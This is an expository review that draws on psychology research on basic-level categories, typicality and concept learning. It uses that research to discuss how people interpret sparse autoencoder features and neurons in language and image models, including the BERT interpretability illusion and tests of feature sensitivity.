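Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level in terms of cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Wings have high cue validity for "bird" because most things with wings are birds. They defined a category's cue validity as the sum of the values for its attributes, and proposed that this sum is highest at the basic level. The sum would be low for furniture, whose members share few attributes, and for kitchen chairs, which share most of their attributes with other chairs.

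Broadening a category can never lower the probability that an object with a given attribute belongs to it. Every bird is an animal, so an object with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Corter and Gluck (1992) credit Gregory Murphy with this objection in *Explaining Basic Categories*. They also describe the opposite measure, category validity, which is the probability that a member of a category has a given attribute. It tends to be highest for the narrowest category, because its members vary least.

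An invented example shows both problems. Suppose a house contains 100 objects. Fifty are pieces of furniture, 20 of those are chairs, and 10 of the chairs are kitchen chairs. The table shows how many objects in each group have each attribute.

| Attribute | All 100 objects | 50 pieces of furniture | 20 chairs | 10 kitchen chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a seat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Has a back | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
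| Is wooden | 50 | 35 | 14 | 9 |

The cue validity of "is wooden" is 35/50 for furniture, 14/50 for chairs and 9/50 for kitchen chairs. Total cue validity across all three attributes is highest for the broadest category, at 2.70 for furniture, 2.28 for chairs and 1.18 for kitchen chairs. Total category validity increases as the categories get narrower, from 1.50 for furniture to 2.70 for chairs and 2.90 for kitchen chairs.

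Rosch and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a true probability would always favour the broadest category, but said that their sum was not a probability. The sum covers only a category's own attributes. If an attribute counts only when most members have it, furniture keeps only "is wooden" and its total falls to 0.70, well below the total for chairs. But the result then depends on the rule for deciding which attributes count.

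Corter and Gluck started instead from what a category is for. They proposed that a category is useful to the extent that knowing an object belongs to it helps people predict the object's attributes. Their measure, category utility, is

utility of c = P(c) × the sum, over all attributes a, of [P(a | c)² − P(a)²]

Here P(c) is the proportion of objects that belong to category c, P(a) is the proportion of objects that have attribute a, and P(a | c) is the proportion of members of c that have attribute a.

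The squares come from an assumption about how people guess. In the invented house, 20% of objects have a seat. Someone who knows this, but knows nothing about a particular object, guesses "it has a seat" 20% of the time. The guess and the fact coincide in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. If the person learns that the object is a chair, they guess "seat" every time and are always right, a gain of 0.96. Multiplying by P(c) allows for how often this information is available. The utility of "chair" is therefore

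0.2 × [(1 − 0.04) + (1 − 0.04) + (0.49 − 0.25)] = 0.432

| Measure | Furniture | Chair | Kitchen chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cue validity | 2.70 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| Total category validity | 1.50 | 2.70 | 2.90 |
| Category utility | 0.240 | 0.432 | 0.248 |

The middle level, "chair", is now the best of the three. Knowing that an object is furniture barely helps in predicting whether it has a seat. "Kitchen chair" improves on "chair" only in predicting whether the object is made of wood, and it covers half as many objects.

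Corter and Gluck calculated category utility from the attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. In all nine comparisons, the basic category scored higher than the categories above and below it. But this test favored the basic level, because the calculation for furniture used all furniture as its background population. Learning that something was furniture therefore could not improve any guess about its attributes, and the top level scored zero. When the researchers added an invented superordinate category, the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine comparisons. They argued that this version was too hard on the basic level, because the invented category shared no attributes with the real one. Either way, the most useful level depends on what else is in the population.

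The level of detail people prefer is not always the middle one. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, analysed an experiment in which people learned one of three artificial hierarchies. People responded fastest at the top level in one hierarchy, the middle in another and the bottom in the third. Cue validity was highest at the top in all three, so it matched the fastest level in only one. One version of category utility correctly predicted the order of response speeds in all three hierarchies, and another did so except for one tie.

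*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) also treats categories as aids to prediction. It proposes that people learn the categories that have the greatest mutual information with the attributes they experience. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

### Parts and contrasts

Category utility treats all attributes alike, but most of the attributes people list for objects at the basic level are parts, such as handles and legs. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) separated parts from other attributes in Rosch and colleagues' corrected lists. Parts made up 20% of the attributes at the superordinate level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the subordinate level. A part usually has both a characteristic look and a use. A seat, for example, is a flat surface at a certain height, and people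 sit on it. Tversky and Hemenway argued that this is why the same level stands out in objects' shapes, their names and the way people handle them.

Murphy (1991) concluded in *Parts in object concepts* that parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level. He invented categories of rectangles that differed in size, colour, border and texture, and the middle level still behaved as basic, although its members had no parts in common. In other experiments, the basic level lost its advantage when attributes such as colour and texture conflicted with the parts. This matters for features that respond to text, because a passage about baseball has no parts like legs or a handle. Murphy also cites studies that found basic levels for events, personality types and computer programs, which makes it more plausible that kinds of text have them too.

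Tversky and Hemenway also found that people leave out much of what they know. People list fewer parts for "desk lamp" than for "lamp", although they agree that a desk lamp has all the parts of a lamp. They are likely to mention a trunk when describing a tree but not when describing a pine, since other trees have trunks too. People seem to describe a thing by how it differs from others at the same level. Someone describing a network feature may do the same, so their description would depend on what they compare it with. An interpreter who has just looked at a feature for tennis might describe the next one as "baseball" and leave out that it responds only to baseball scores.

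### Experts and finer levels

One participant in research by Rosch and colleagues, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes for airplanes than most people, who listed only a few. He also pictured planes from underneath, with their engines. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) followed this up with dog experts and birdwatchers who had at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices for the other's animals.

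Twelve bird experts and twelve dog experts listed attributes. Outside their own field, they added far more attributes at the level of "bird" or "dog" than at the level of "robin" or "beagle". In their own field, they added almost as many at the finer level as at the broader one. About three-quarters of the attributes they listed at that finer level applied to only one of the four breeds or species in the study, so they were not just describing the features all birds or dogs share in more detail.

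In a naming test, birdwatchers used specific names such as "robin" for 74% of the bird pictures, while dog experts used specific names for 40% of the dog pictures. Outside their own field, the two groups together used specific names for only 21% of the pictures. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that birdwatchers name more specifically because they practise identifying species on sight, whereas dog experts mostly train and breed one or two kinds of dog. The way people use their knowledge may therefore affect their naming as much as the amount they know.

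The researchers also measured how quickly people confirmed that a picture matched a name. The table gives the average times in milliseconds.

| Participants and pictures | Subordinate name | Basic name | Superordinate name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatchers, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Birdwatchers, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

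Experts were about as fast with the specific name as with the basic one in their own field, but about 90 milliseconds slower with the specific name outside it. Johnson and Mervis (1997) also found that experts could categorize objects as quickly at the specific, or subordinate, level as at the basic level.

Tanaka and Taylor conclude from these results that experts gain easier access to the finer level without losing the ordinary one. They don't think expertise moves the basic level down, because even for an expert, "dog" is still the most general level at which the animals have similar shapes. The practical consequence for an interpreter is much the same either way, since an expert can use either level and a novice is largely limited to one.

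Even novices recognize some specific categories easily. Tanaka and Taylor cite an experiment by Murphy and Brownell in which people confirmed that a picture showed a penguin faster than they confirmed that it showed a bird. Penguins look so unlike other birds that "penguin" is both informative and distinctive. A narrow learned feature might be easy to recognize for the same reason.

### The best level for prediction

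Experiments on naming and speed do not show which categories people trust when they generalize to new cases. Medin and Waxman's *Conceptual organization* describes studies that tested this directly. Participants learned, for example, that downy woodpeckers have a certain enzyme, then judged how likely it was that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it. If "bird" is the basic level for this task too, confidence should be fairly high for woodpeckers and birds, then fall sharply for animals.

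Instead, the sharp fall came between "woodpecker" and "bird". This was true of American students who knew little about nature and of Itzaj Maya men and women in Guatemala, who know a great deal about the plants and animals of their rainforest. The students did not take a naming test, so the comparison with Rosch and colleagues' students is indirect, but it suggests that people who would call a woodpecker a "bird" may use a narrower category when they make predictions.

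### What this implies for learned features

These findings suggest that people can most easily name a feature that responds to a category at their own basic level. Given three image features, one each for animals, birds and sparrows, a layperson should name the bird feature most easily. Shown examples from the sparrow feature, they might well label it "birds" and wrongly expect it to respond to hawks. A birdwatcher should be more likely to label it "sparrows" and correctly predict that it will not respond to hawks.

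This is an inference from studies of ordinary objects and animals, not of networks. To test it, a researcher could show laypeople and birdwatchers the same examples from all three features, then ask them to name each feature and predict its response to new pictures, including hawks. A feature for dog breeds would serve as a control, because birdwatchers should have no advantage with it.

The enzyme studies are a reason to collect predictions as well as names. A layperson who describes a feature as "birds" may still expect it to respond more strongly to another small brown bird than to a hawk, and would then understand the feature better than their description suggests. In the naming studies, people default to basic names even when they know more specific ones, so the wording of the question may also matter. Asking "How does this differ from a feature for birds in general?" might bring out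 knowledge that "What does this respond to?" does not.

Sparse autoencoders are not trained to produce readable features, so their features need not be at anyone's basic level, and larger autoencoders may have more features below that level. Some features may not belong to any familiar hierarchy. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, stresses that the clusters of attributes behind human categories exist in the world as people perceive it, and that a dog, with its keener sense of smell, would perceive different clusters. A network may likewise pick up regularities that people do not notice and have no existing name for at any level.

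Category utility can't be used to determine which features are readable either. The formula multiplies by the category's frequency, so rare categories always score low. Arabic script is so rare in Bricken and colleagues' training data that no single attribute could add more than 0.0013 to its utility, yet most people would find the script easy to name. The measure is better suited to comparing nested categories in a known population, such as sport, baseball and baseball scores in a collection of news articles. Even then, someone would first have to find out which attributes of the articles readers notice.

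## Typicality ratings and the limits of showing only the strongest activations

In psychology, typicality is how good an example of its category an item seems to people. It affects how quickly people recognise an item, how easily they learn it and how sure they are that it belongs to the category. Typicality matters for interpretability because people interpreting a feature usually see only the inputs that activate it most strongly. These inputs should be a good place to start if they are the feature's typical cases, because typical members make an ordinary category easier to learn. Otherwise, the interpreter may learn a different category from the one the feature responds to.

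### Scoring family resemblance

Wittgenstein could find nothing common to all games, and he suggested that a category's members may resemble one another as relatives do, each sharing something with some of the others. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, turned this idea into a score. They chose 20 members of each of six broad categories, ranging from very good examples to poor ones. Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items, one from each category, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then deleted attributes that were obviously false and added those that applied to an item but that students had listed only for other members of its category.

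Each attribute was given one point for every member of the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance score was the total for all its attributes. If 15 of the 20 pieces of furniture had legs, "has legs" would add 15 points to the score of each of those 15 items. Other students had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The table shows how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 would mean they were identical. It also shows how many attributes the five most typical members had in common, and how many the five least typical members did.

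| Category | Correlation between family resemblance and typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical members | Attributes shared by the five least typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

No category had more than one attribute that all 20 members shared. Yet participants who learned of the results, and later audiences, generally insisted that there must be many such attributes. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and those examples do have a lot in common. An interpreter who looks only at a feature's five strongest-activating examples could get the same false impression of the full set. Any attribute the five share could also describe the feature, and the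 five examples alone give no reason to prefer one.

Typical members also have less in common with other categories. Rosch and Mervis collected ratings and attribute lists for 15 pictures of chairs and 15 of cars. The more typical a chair was, the fewer attributes it shared with sofas, stools and cushions (correlation −0.67). The same was true of cars compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (correlation −0.86). Judging typicality therefore depends partly on knowing the alternatives, which a page of top activations does not show.

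### Effects on speed and learning

People learned what furniture is long ago, so ratings of furniture cannot show whether family resemblance causes typicality. To test this, Rosch and Mervis taught 30 students new categories made of letter strings. One category contained JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. A string's family resemblance score is the sum, over its letters, of the number of strings in the category that contain each letter. M and Q each appear in five strings, while J and S each appear in only one, so the two middle strings score 21 and the two end strings score 15. Students saw the letters of each string in scrambled order and learned to tell these strings from those of a second category that shared no letters with the first.

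For categories with this structure, students made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings while learning, compared with 5.5 on the end strings. After practice, they took 560 milliseconds to classify a middle string and 692 milliseconds to classify an end string, and they ranked the middle strings as better examples. In control categories where every string had the same family resemblance, there were no significant differences between strings. In a further experiment, the control strings varied in how many letters they shared with the opposing category. Students made 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most.

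Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, an introductory textbook chapter, lists further effects of typicality. People learn typical members of a category first, understand references to them more easily, and tend to mention them before atypical ones, as in "apples and lemons". Familiarity somewhat influences typicality but does not explain most of it. For example, people may see rugs as often as tables, but they consider a table a much better example of furniture.

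Typicality effects can make a test of understanding too easy. If researchers test people only on typical inputs, even those who don't know where the feature stops responding will answer quickly and accurately.

### Disagreement about borderline cases

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students to judge whether the item in each of 540 pairs, such as "apple–fruit", belonged to the category. The students judged all the pairs again in a second session, and 24 other students rated how typical the items were. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but on items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. According to a textbook quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, they changed their answers 22% of the time for intermediate items and under 3% of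 the time for the best examples and clear non-members. Carelessness would not explain this difference, because it would have affected the clear cases too.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of these items. For 324 of them, between 5% and 95% of the judges had said that the item belonged. He found that typicality predicted this percentage well:

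proportion answering "yes" ≈ Φ(0.57t − 2.91)

Here t is the item's typicality rating on a ten-point scale, adjusted for differences between categories, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 without a step that would mark the edge of a category. The predicted share of judges saying yes is 50% at a rating of 5.1, about 71% at 6.1, and 95% at 8. The predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the real proportions, or 0.85 for the 324 disputed items alone.

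*A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) uses a statistical model to separate two reasons people can disagree about whether something belongs to a category. One person may think of sport as strenuous and another as governed by rules, so they use different criteria to decide whether darts is a sport. Or they may both think of sport as strenuous but disagree about whether hiking is strenuous enough to count.

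One person's criteria can also change over time. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, had 60 students judge 132 pairs in two sessions, and traced several of the reversals to students adopting different criteria the second time. A feature description such as "sports" also leaves the criteria unstated, so two people could make opposite predictions about a passage on chess, and one person could do so on different days.

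### Good examples and full members

Typicality is different from category membership, although it predicts membership very well. A passage from a linguistics textbook by Croft and Cruse, quoted in *odd number in cognitive linguistics of* (2019), describes well-known evidence for this distinction. In 1983, Armstrong and colleagues found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, although every whole number is either odd or not. One proposed explanation is that people have both a definition, which determines membership, and a prototype, which affects how good an example seems.

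Hampton also found 36 items that people accepted as category members much more or less often than their typicality ratings predicted. People were less likely to count whales, porpoises and seals as fish than the ratings predicted, and more likely to count tomatoes and olives as fruit. Appearance seems to affect typicality more than membership. Unfamiliar animals such as the lamprey got lower typicality ratings than expected from how often people accepted them as members. Mere association seems to have raised the ratings of orange juice as a fruit and autumn as a weather phenomenon.

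Typicality and membership can differ even more clearly when a category has two clusters. Hampton describes a study by Rips and Collins in which participants saw a graph of the heights of a group of schoolchildren and their fathers. They rated a person of average height, too tall for a child and too short for a father, as more typical of the group than someone of a common height, but less likely to belong to it. A polysemantic feature can also have two clusters. The result suggests that people who see how a feature's cases are distributed may predict its responses correctly even if their idea of a typical case is misleading.

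The best example of a category also need not resemble its average member. Barsalou (1983) studied ad hoc categories, which people put together for a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet. Like ordinary categories, they range from clear members through unclear cases to clear non-members. But their best members are those closest to an ideal, meaning whatever would serve the goal best. The ideal diet food has zero calories, for example, although few foods have none (*Ad Hoc Categories*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Later research found that ideals also help determine typicality in ordinary categories.

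The examples that activate a feature most strongly may be closer to ideals than to averages. A page containing only baseball scores might activate a baseball-score feature more strongly than a match report that mentions the score once, although match reports are far more common. An ideal gives only partial information about a category. Someone who knows that the ideal diet food has zero calories knows that diet foods vary in calories, but not how many calories are too many or what people on diets usually eat.

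Researchers can test whether the inputs that activate a feature most strongly seem typical to people. They could sample inputs from the feature's whole activation range, ask one group of people to list each input's attributes and another to rate how well each input fits the feature's description, then compare both sets of results with the activations.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

The strongest activations can also depend on which dataset an interpreter searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of single neurons in the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages chosen for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

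On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and mostly described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences were about characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each interpretation would have looked convincing to someone who had searched only that collection.

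To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the program had chosen each set. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained those with the strongest activations along a random direction in activation space, and some were random samples. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random samples. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

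The most worrying result for interpreters is that random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced clear themes in their top ten examples as often as single neurons did. A clear theme therefore doesn't by itself show that a neuron has a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together in activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change when the collection does. The number of patterns recorded also varied by annotator, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

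The researchers also looked beyond the top sentences by dividing each collection into five equal groups, from weakest to strongest activation, and counting how often common words appeared in each. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the groups in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases. The actual figure was 23% to 30%, depending on the collection. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the trend was steady in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. Some neurons therefore tracked something consistent, but the words that most often showed steady trends included "can", "is" and "are", which a reader of ten striking sentences would be unlikely to notice.

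These figures describe neurons in an old model, and the study considered whole sentences rather than individual tokens, so they don't show how often SAE features change their apparent meaning from one dataset to another. But the study's two checks, repeating the search on different text and comparing the results with a random direction, work just as well for SAE features.

### Mid-range activations

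Within a single dataset, a feature's apparent meaning can also change with how strongly it activates. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided the activations of image neurons into five ranges and found the best description for each range. One neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. Earlier methods would have described only the top range.

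O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, tested whether mid-range inputs could reveal an association they already knew a network had learned. They trained the network to classify white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position indicated its class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The network classified mainly by shape, but its internal activations showed that it had also learned something about position.

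The six images that most strongly activated the output neuron for "square" were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. The researchers then randomly sampled six images from around the point where the neuron's output changes from positive to negative. Three of these were ovals or hearts on the left, where squares usually appeared in training. One was a square on the left, and the other two were squares elsewhere.

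Half of the mid-range images were clear examples of other shapes in the place where the network had learned to expect squares. If activation measured typicality, we would expect mid-range images to be poor squares, such as squares with rounded corners. The demonstration uses only a few images from an artificial dataset, and the researchers knew what to look for. They also used mid-range images to retrain classifiers of real photographs, which made the classifiers less reliant on coincidental cues such as the background behind a bird.

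### Testing whether a feature responds to similar inputs

Sampling weaker activations still shows only inputs that activate the feature, so it can't reveal inputs that seem to belong but don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such inputs by generating new texts. For each SAE feature, they gave a language model 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten of them from among the strongest activations, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. If the examples all mention watermelons, the new texts should too. The feature's sensitivity is the proportion of the new texts that activate it.

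The researchers gave the model no description of the feature because automated descriptions were sometimes too general. With such a description, the feature might not activate on the new texts even if nothing was wrong with it. Leaving out the description makes a low score more likely to reflect the feature itself.

They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that were active often enough to supply 15 examples and still responded to at least 90% of those examples after shortening. Most had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth.

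A low score could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts, so annotators compared new texts with real examples without knowing where each one came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They also rated every text written for some other feature as weakly related or unrelated, so they could recognise a mismatch.

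People who look at the examples of a feature with low sensitivity would form a category broader than the set of inputs it responds to. If a feature responds to only half of the texts that resemble its examples (a sensitivity of 0.5), and people can't tell which half, they will predict its response to such texts correctly only half the time, however well they understand the examples. Feature absorption could cause this low sensitivity. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because a separate algebra feature activates instead.

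Only about 6% of the highly interpretable features in this sample had low sensitivity. But the sample left out rare features and those that need a long context, so the figure may not hold for the whole SAE. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. The test records only whether a feature responds, not how strongly.

### Sampling across the activation range

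An invented example shows what each part of the activation range contributes. Suppose a feature responds strongly to baseball scores and weakly to a mixture of baseball scores and times of day. A researcher collects ten strongly activating passages, ten weakly activating passages (five with scores and five with times of day), and ten sports reports that contain neither and do not activate the feature. The table shows how many passages of each kind three descriptions of the feature would correctly classify as activating it or not.

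| Description | 10 strong activations | 10 weak activations | 10 inactive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Baseball scores | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Baseball scores and times of day | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The strong activations don't distinguish between the three descriptions. The weak ones reveal the times of day, and the inactive passages show that "sport" is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) makes the general point that asking people whether a description fits a neuron's top inputs measures only recall, the proportion of those inputs that the description covers, so broadening a description can never lower its score. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead measures the correlation between a description and the activations across all inputs.

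Researchers have to sample each range of activation separately, because most features are rarely active and a purely random sample would include few examples of a given feature being active. A random thousand tokens from Bricken and colleagues' training data, for example, would contain only about one in Arabic script. To estimate how often a description is right overall, researchers then have to weight the results by how common each range is.

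There is still a case for paying more attention to strong activations. A feature contributes to an SAE's reconstruction in proportion to its activation, so weak activations usually matter less to the reconstruction. Someone who only wants to know what a feature does at full strength may reasonably ignore times of day, but someone who wants to use the feature as a detector can't, because any time of day could cause a false positive.

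### The best score people could reach

Tests that include weak activations and near misses will contain more borderline cases, on which people contradict themselves. This limits the score anyone can achieve. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a question with probability p and decides afresh each time they see it. The chance that two answers differ is

2p(1 − p)

McCloskey and Glucksberg's students reversed 22% of their answers on intermediate items. If every item were equally uncertain, a student would give their usual answer about 87% of the time, so they would score only 87% even if that answer were always correct. A student who tossed a coin on 44% of the items and was certain about the rest would have the same reversal rate, but their best possible score would be 78%. For clear items with a reversal rate of 3%, the same calculations put the limit between 97% and 98.5%.

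Disagreement between people limits a group's score in a similar way. If 70% of people who read the description "sports" think it covers chess, the group cannot average more than 70% on a passage about chess, whether or not the feature responds to it.

These limits apply to people who rely on an everyday category and have to answer yes or no. The feature has an exact boundary, so people might do better after practice with feedback. They could also express uncertainty if the test used ratings. Combining several people's answers would remove some random variation, but would not help if most of them had chosen the wrong criterion. Researchers could estimate the limit for a particular test by asking each participant some of the questions twice. If participants reverse a fifth of their answers on borderline inputs, a score of 80% on those inputs may be close to the best they could do.

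## Which groupings people can learn from examples

An interpreter usually has to learn a feature's category from examples, and some categories are much harder to learn this way than others, even when people agree about which items belong. Psychologists have studied this by having people sort the same few items repeatedly, correcting them after each mistake, until they make no more errors. They have also shown people one to three examples of a new category and asked what else belongs to it. These experiments are closer to the situation of an interpreter looking at top activations, who gets no corrections. But the sorting experiments show more clearly which groupings are inherently hard to learn.

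### Six ways to divide eight figures

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the sorting experiment from which most later work starts. It used eight figures that differ in three attributes with two values each, such as square or triangle, black or white, and large or small. Four of the figures belong to category A and four to category B. There are 70 ways to choose four figures out of eight, but most of them repeat another with the attributes swapped. Sorting by colour, for instance, is the same kind of problem as sorting by shape. Without these repeats, there are six types.

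| Type | Example of a category A | Errors on trials 17–32 |
|---|---|---|
| I | The squares | 2.5% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 15.6% |
| III | Large squares and small black figures | 28.6% |
| IV | Figures that are at least two of square, black and large | 29.5% |
| V | The squares, except that the small white square swaps places with the small white triangle | 33.1% |
| VI | The large black square, small white square, small black triangle and large white triangle | 34.1% |

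The error rates come from Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), who repeated the study in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* because the original had only six participants. They tested 120 students, each on two of the six problems, using solid or dotted lines in place of black and white. A computer showed one figure at a time, and the student chose a category and got feedback. Practice ended after 32 correct answers in a row or after 400 trials.

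The order of difficulty matched the original. Students needed an average of 44 trials for Type I and 85 for Type II. Types III, IV and V took 122, 127 and 134 trials, which did not differ significantly, and Type VI took longest. Only 6 of the 240 attempts failed. People can learn even a category with no simple rule if it has four members and they get enough corrections.

Type II was the surprise. A black square and a white triangle share neither shape nor colour, yet people learned to group them faster than they learned Type IV, whose members all resemble a large black square. Theories in which people simply generalise from each figure to similar ones predict the opposite. In the exemplar model, the chance of sorting a Type II figure correctly works out as

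(1 + s²) ÷ (1 + s)²

where s is the similarity of two figures that differ only in shape or only in colour. If s is 0.3 for every attribute, this is 64%, while the average for Type IV is 72%.

Shepard and colleagues suggested that people learning Type II stop attending to size and concentrate on shape and colour. If they spread the same total attention over two attributes instead of three, differences in shape and colour count for more, s falls from 0.3 to about 0.16, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 76%, higher than for Type IV. Ignoring an attribute wouldn't help with Type IV, where all three matter equally.

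### Less obvious attributes

Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, objected that showing people large black squares is hardly different from showing them the experimenter's list of 0s and 1s. He used patterned squares with subtler differences, such as a smooth or dotted texture and the presence or absence of a diagonal line. The advantage for either-or categories disappeared: 109 students averaged 71% correct while learning one like Type II and 72% while learning a family-resemblance category like Type IV. Accuracy was still 95% for a category defined by one attribute.

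In another experiment, the squares varied in five attributes. Students averaged 73% on the either-or category and 68% on a family-resemblance category that included borderline members, which had only three of the five typical values. When Kurtz left out the borderline members, the family-resemblance average rose to 81%. Those students had half as many squares to learn and saw each one twice as often, so part of the gain may be due to repetition.

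Average scores don't show how people learned. In a test afterwards, four-fifths of the either-or group scored either above 90% or below 65%, where guessing would give 50%, so most had either found the rule or learned rather little. Half of this group completed an error-free run during practice, compared with under a third of the students who learned family resemblance without borderline members.

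Either-or categories are especially hard for people who are not looking for a rule. Kurtz describes an experiment by Bradley Love in which participants rated how pleasant the figures were instead of trying to classify them. They learned Type IV more easily than Type II, which was as hard for them as Type VI. Smith, Coutinho and Couchman (2011), in *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*, found that both species kept making errors on either-or categories. People can learn such categories quickly if they know which few attributes to consider and are trying to find a rule, so the 1961 result is not good evidence that these categories are easy to learn in general.

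### The length of the shortest description

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed another explanation of the six types, that a category's difficulty is proportional to the length of its shortest logical description. The description may use only "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of attributes in it, counting repeats. "Square and black, or square and white" contains four attributes, but it shortens to "square", so its length is 1. "Square and black, or triangle and white" doesn't shorten, so the length of Type II is 4. Feldman's lengths for Types I to VI were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which fit the order of difficulty exactly.

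He then tested 41 types of category, with three or four attributes and two to four items in the smaller group. The items were cartoon amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. The 215 participants saw every example of a species in the top half of a screen and every non-example in the bottom half. The display lasted 10 to 20 seconds, depending on the size of the smaller group, and participants then sorted the amoebas one at a time. Accuracy fell as the category's description got longer.

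People also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Feldman uses this to explain an old finding that "and" categories are easier than "or" categories. Of the four combinations of two shapes and two colours, "black and square" picks out one and "white or triangular" picks out the other three. Both rules split the combinations the same way, so they have equal logical length and differ only in which group is labelled "examples". This is mildly good news for sparse features, because the inputs that activate such a feature are the smaller group.

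Length and labelling together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. But Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, showed that some of the lengths were wrong. Feldman had shortened his formulas with an approximate method. A more systematic method gives shorter formulas, whose lengths no longer predict the order of difficulty of the six types. For example, the description of Type III in the table above, "large squares and small black figures", mentions only four attribute values. That makes Type III as short as Type II, although students needed 122 trials to learn Type III and 85 to learn Type II. Type IV also shortens, to a length of 5: "square and either black or large, or else black and large".

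The length of a description also depends on the words available. A figure belongs to the Type VI category if an even number of the descriptions "white", "triangular" and "small" apply to it. That sentence mentions three attributes once each, while Feldman's formula needs ten mentions. Someone who had read the sentence could sort the figures perfectly, though slowly, but hardly anyone discovers the rule from the examples.

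The length of a feature description also depends on which words readers already have. "Arabic script" is short because readers have a word for the script. Describing the same set in terms of strokes and dots would take a very long description, and someone who had never seen Arabic would need something closer to that. The number of words in a feature description is therefore a poor guide to how easily a person could learn the feature from examples, unless the words stand for attributes the person already notices.

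### Categories that a weighted sum can separate

A category is linearly separable if its attributes can be weighted so that every member's total is above some cut-off and every non-member's total is below it. Types I and IV are linearly separable, and the other four types are not. In Type IV, if a figure gets one point each for being square, black and large, the members are exactly the figures with two or three points.

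In Type II, a black square and a white triangle are members, while a white square and a black triangle are not. If all four are the same size, the two members together have the same attributes as the two non-members, so the pairs have the same combined total whatever the weights. It is therefore impossible for both members to be above the cut-off and both non-members below it.

People can learn categories that are not linearly separable, which they couldn't do if they sorted only by adding up evidence from separate attributes. Sorting that way should also make separable categories easier, but Nosofsky and colleagues' students learned the non-separable Type II faster than the separable Type IV. In 1981, Douglas Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel directly compared separable categories with similar non-separable ones and found no evidence that the separable ones were easier to learn. Kurtz's results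 fit this if people learn more easily when members are well clear of the cut-off. His five-attribute family-resemblance category was easy without its borderline members and hard with them, although a weighted sum could separate it either way.

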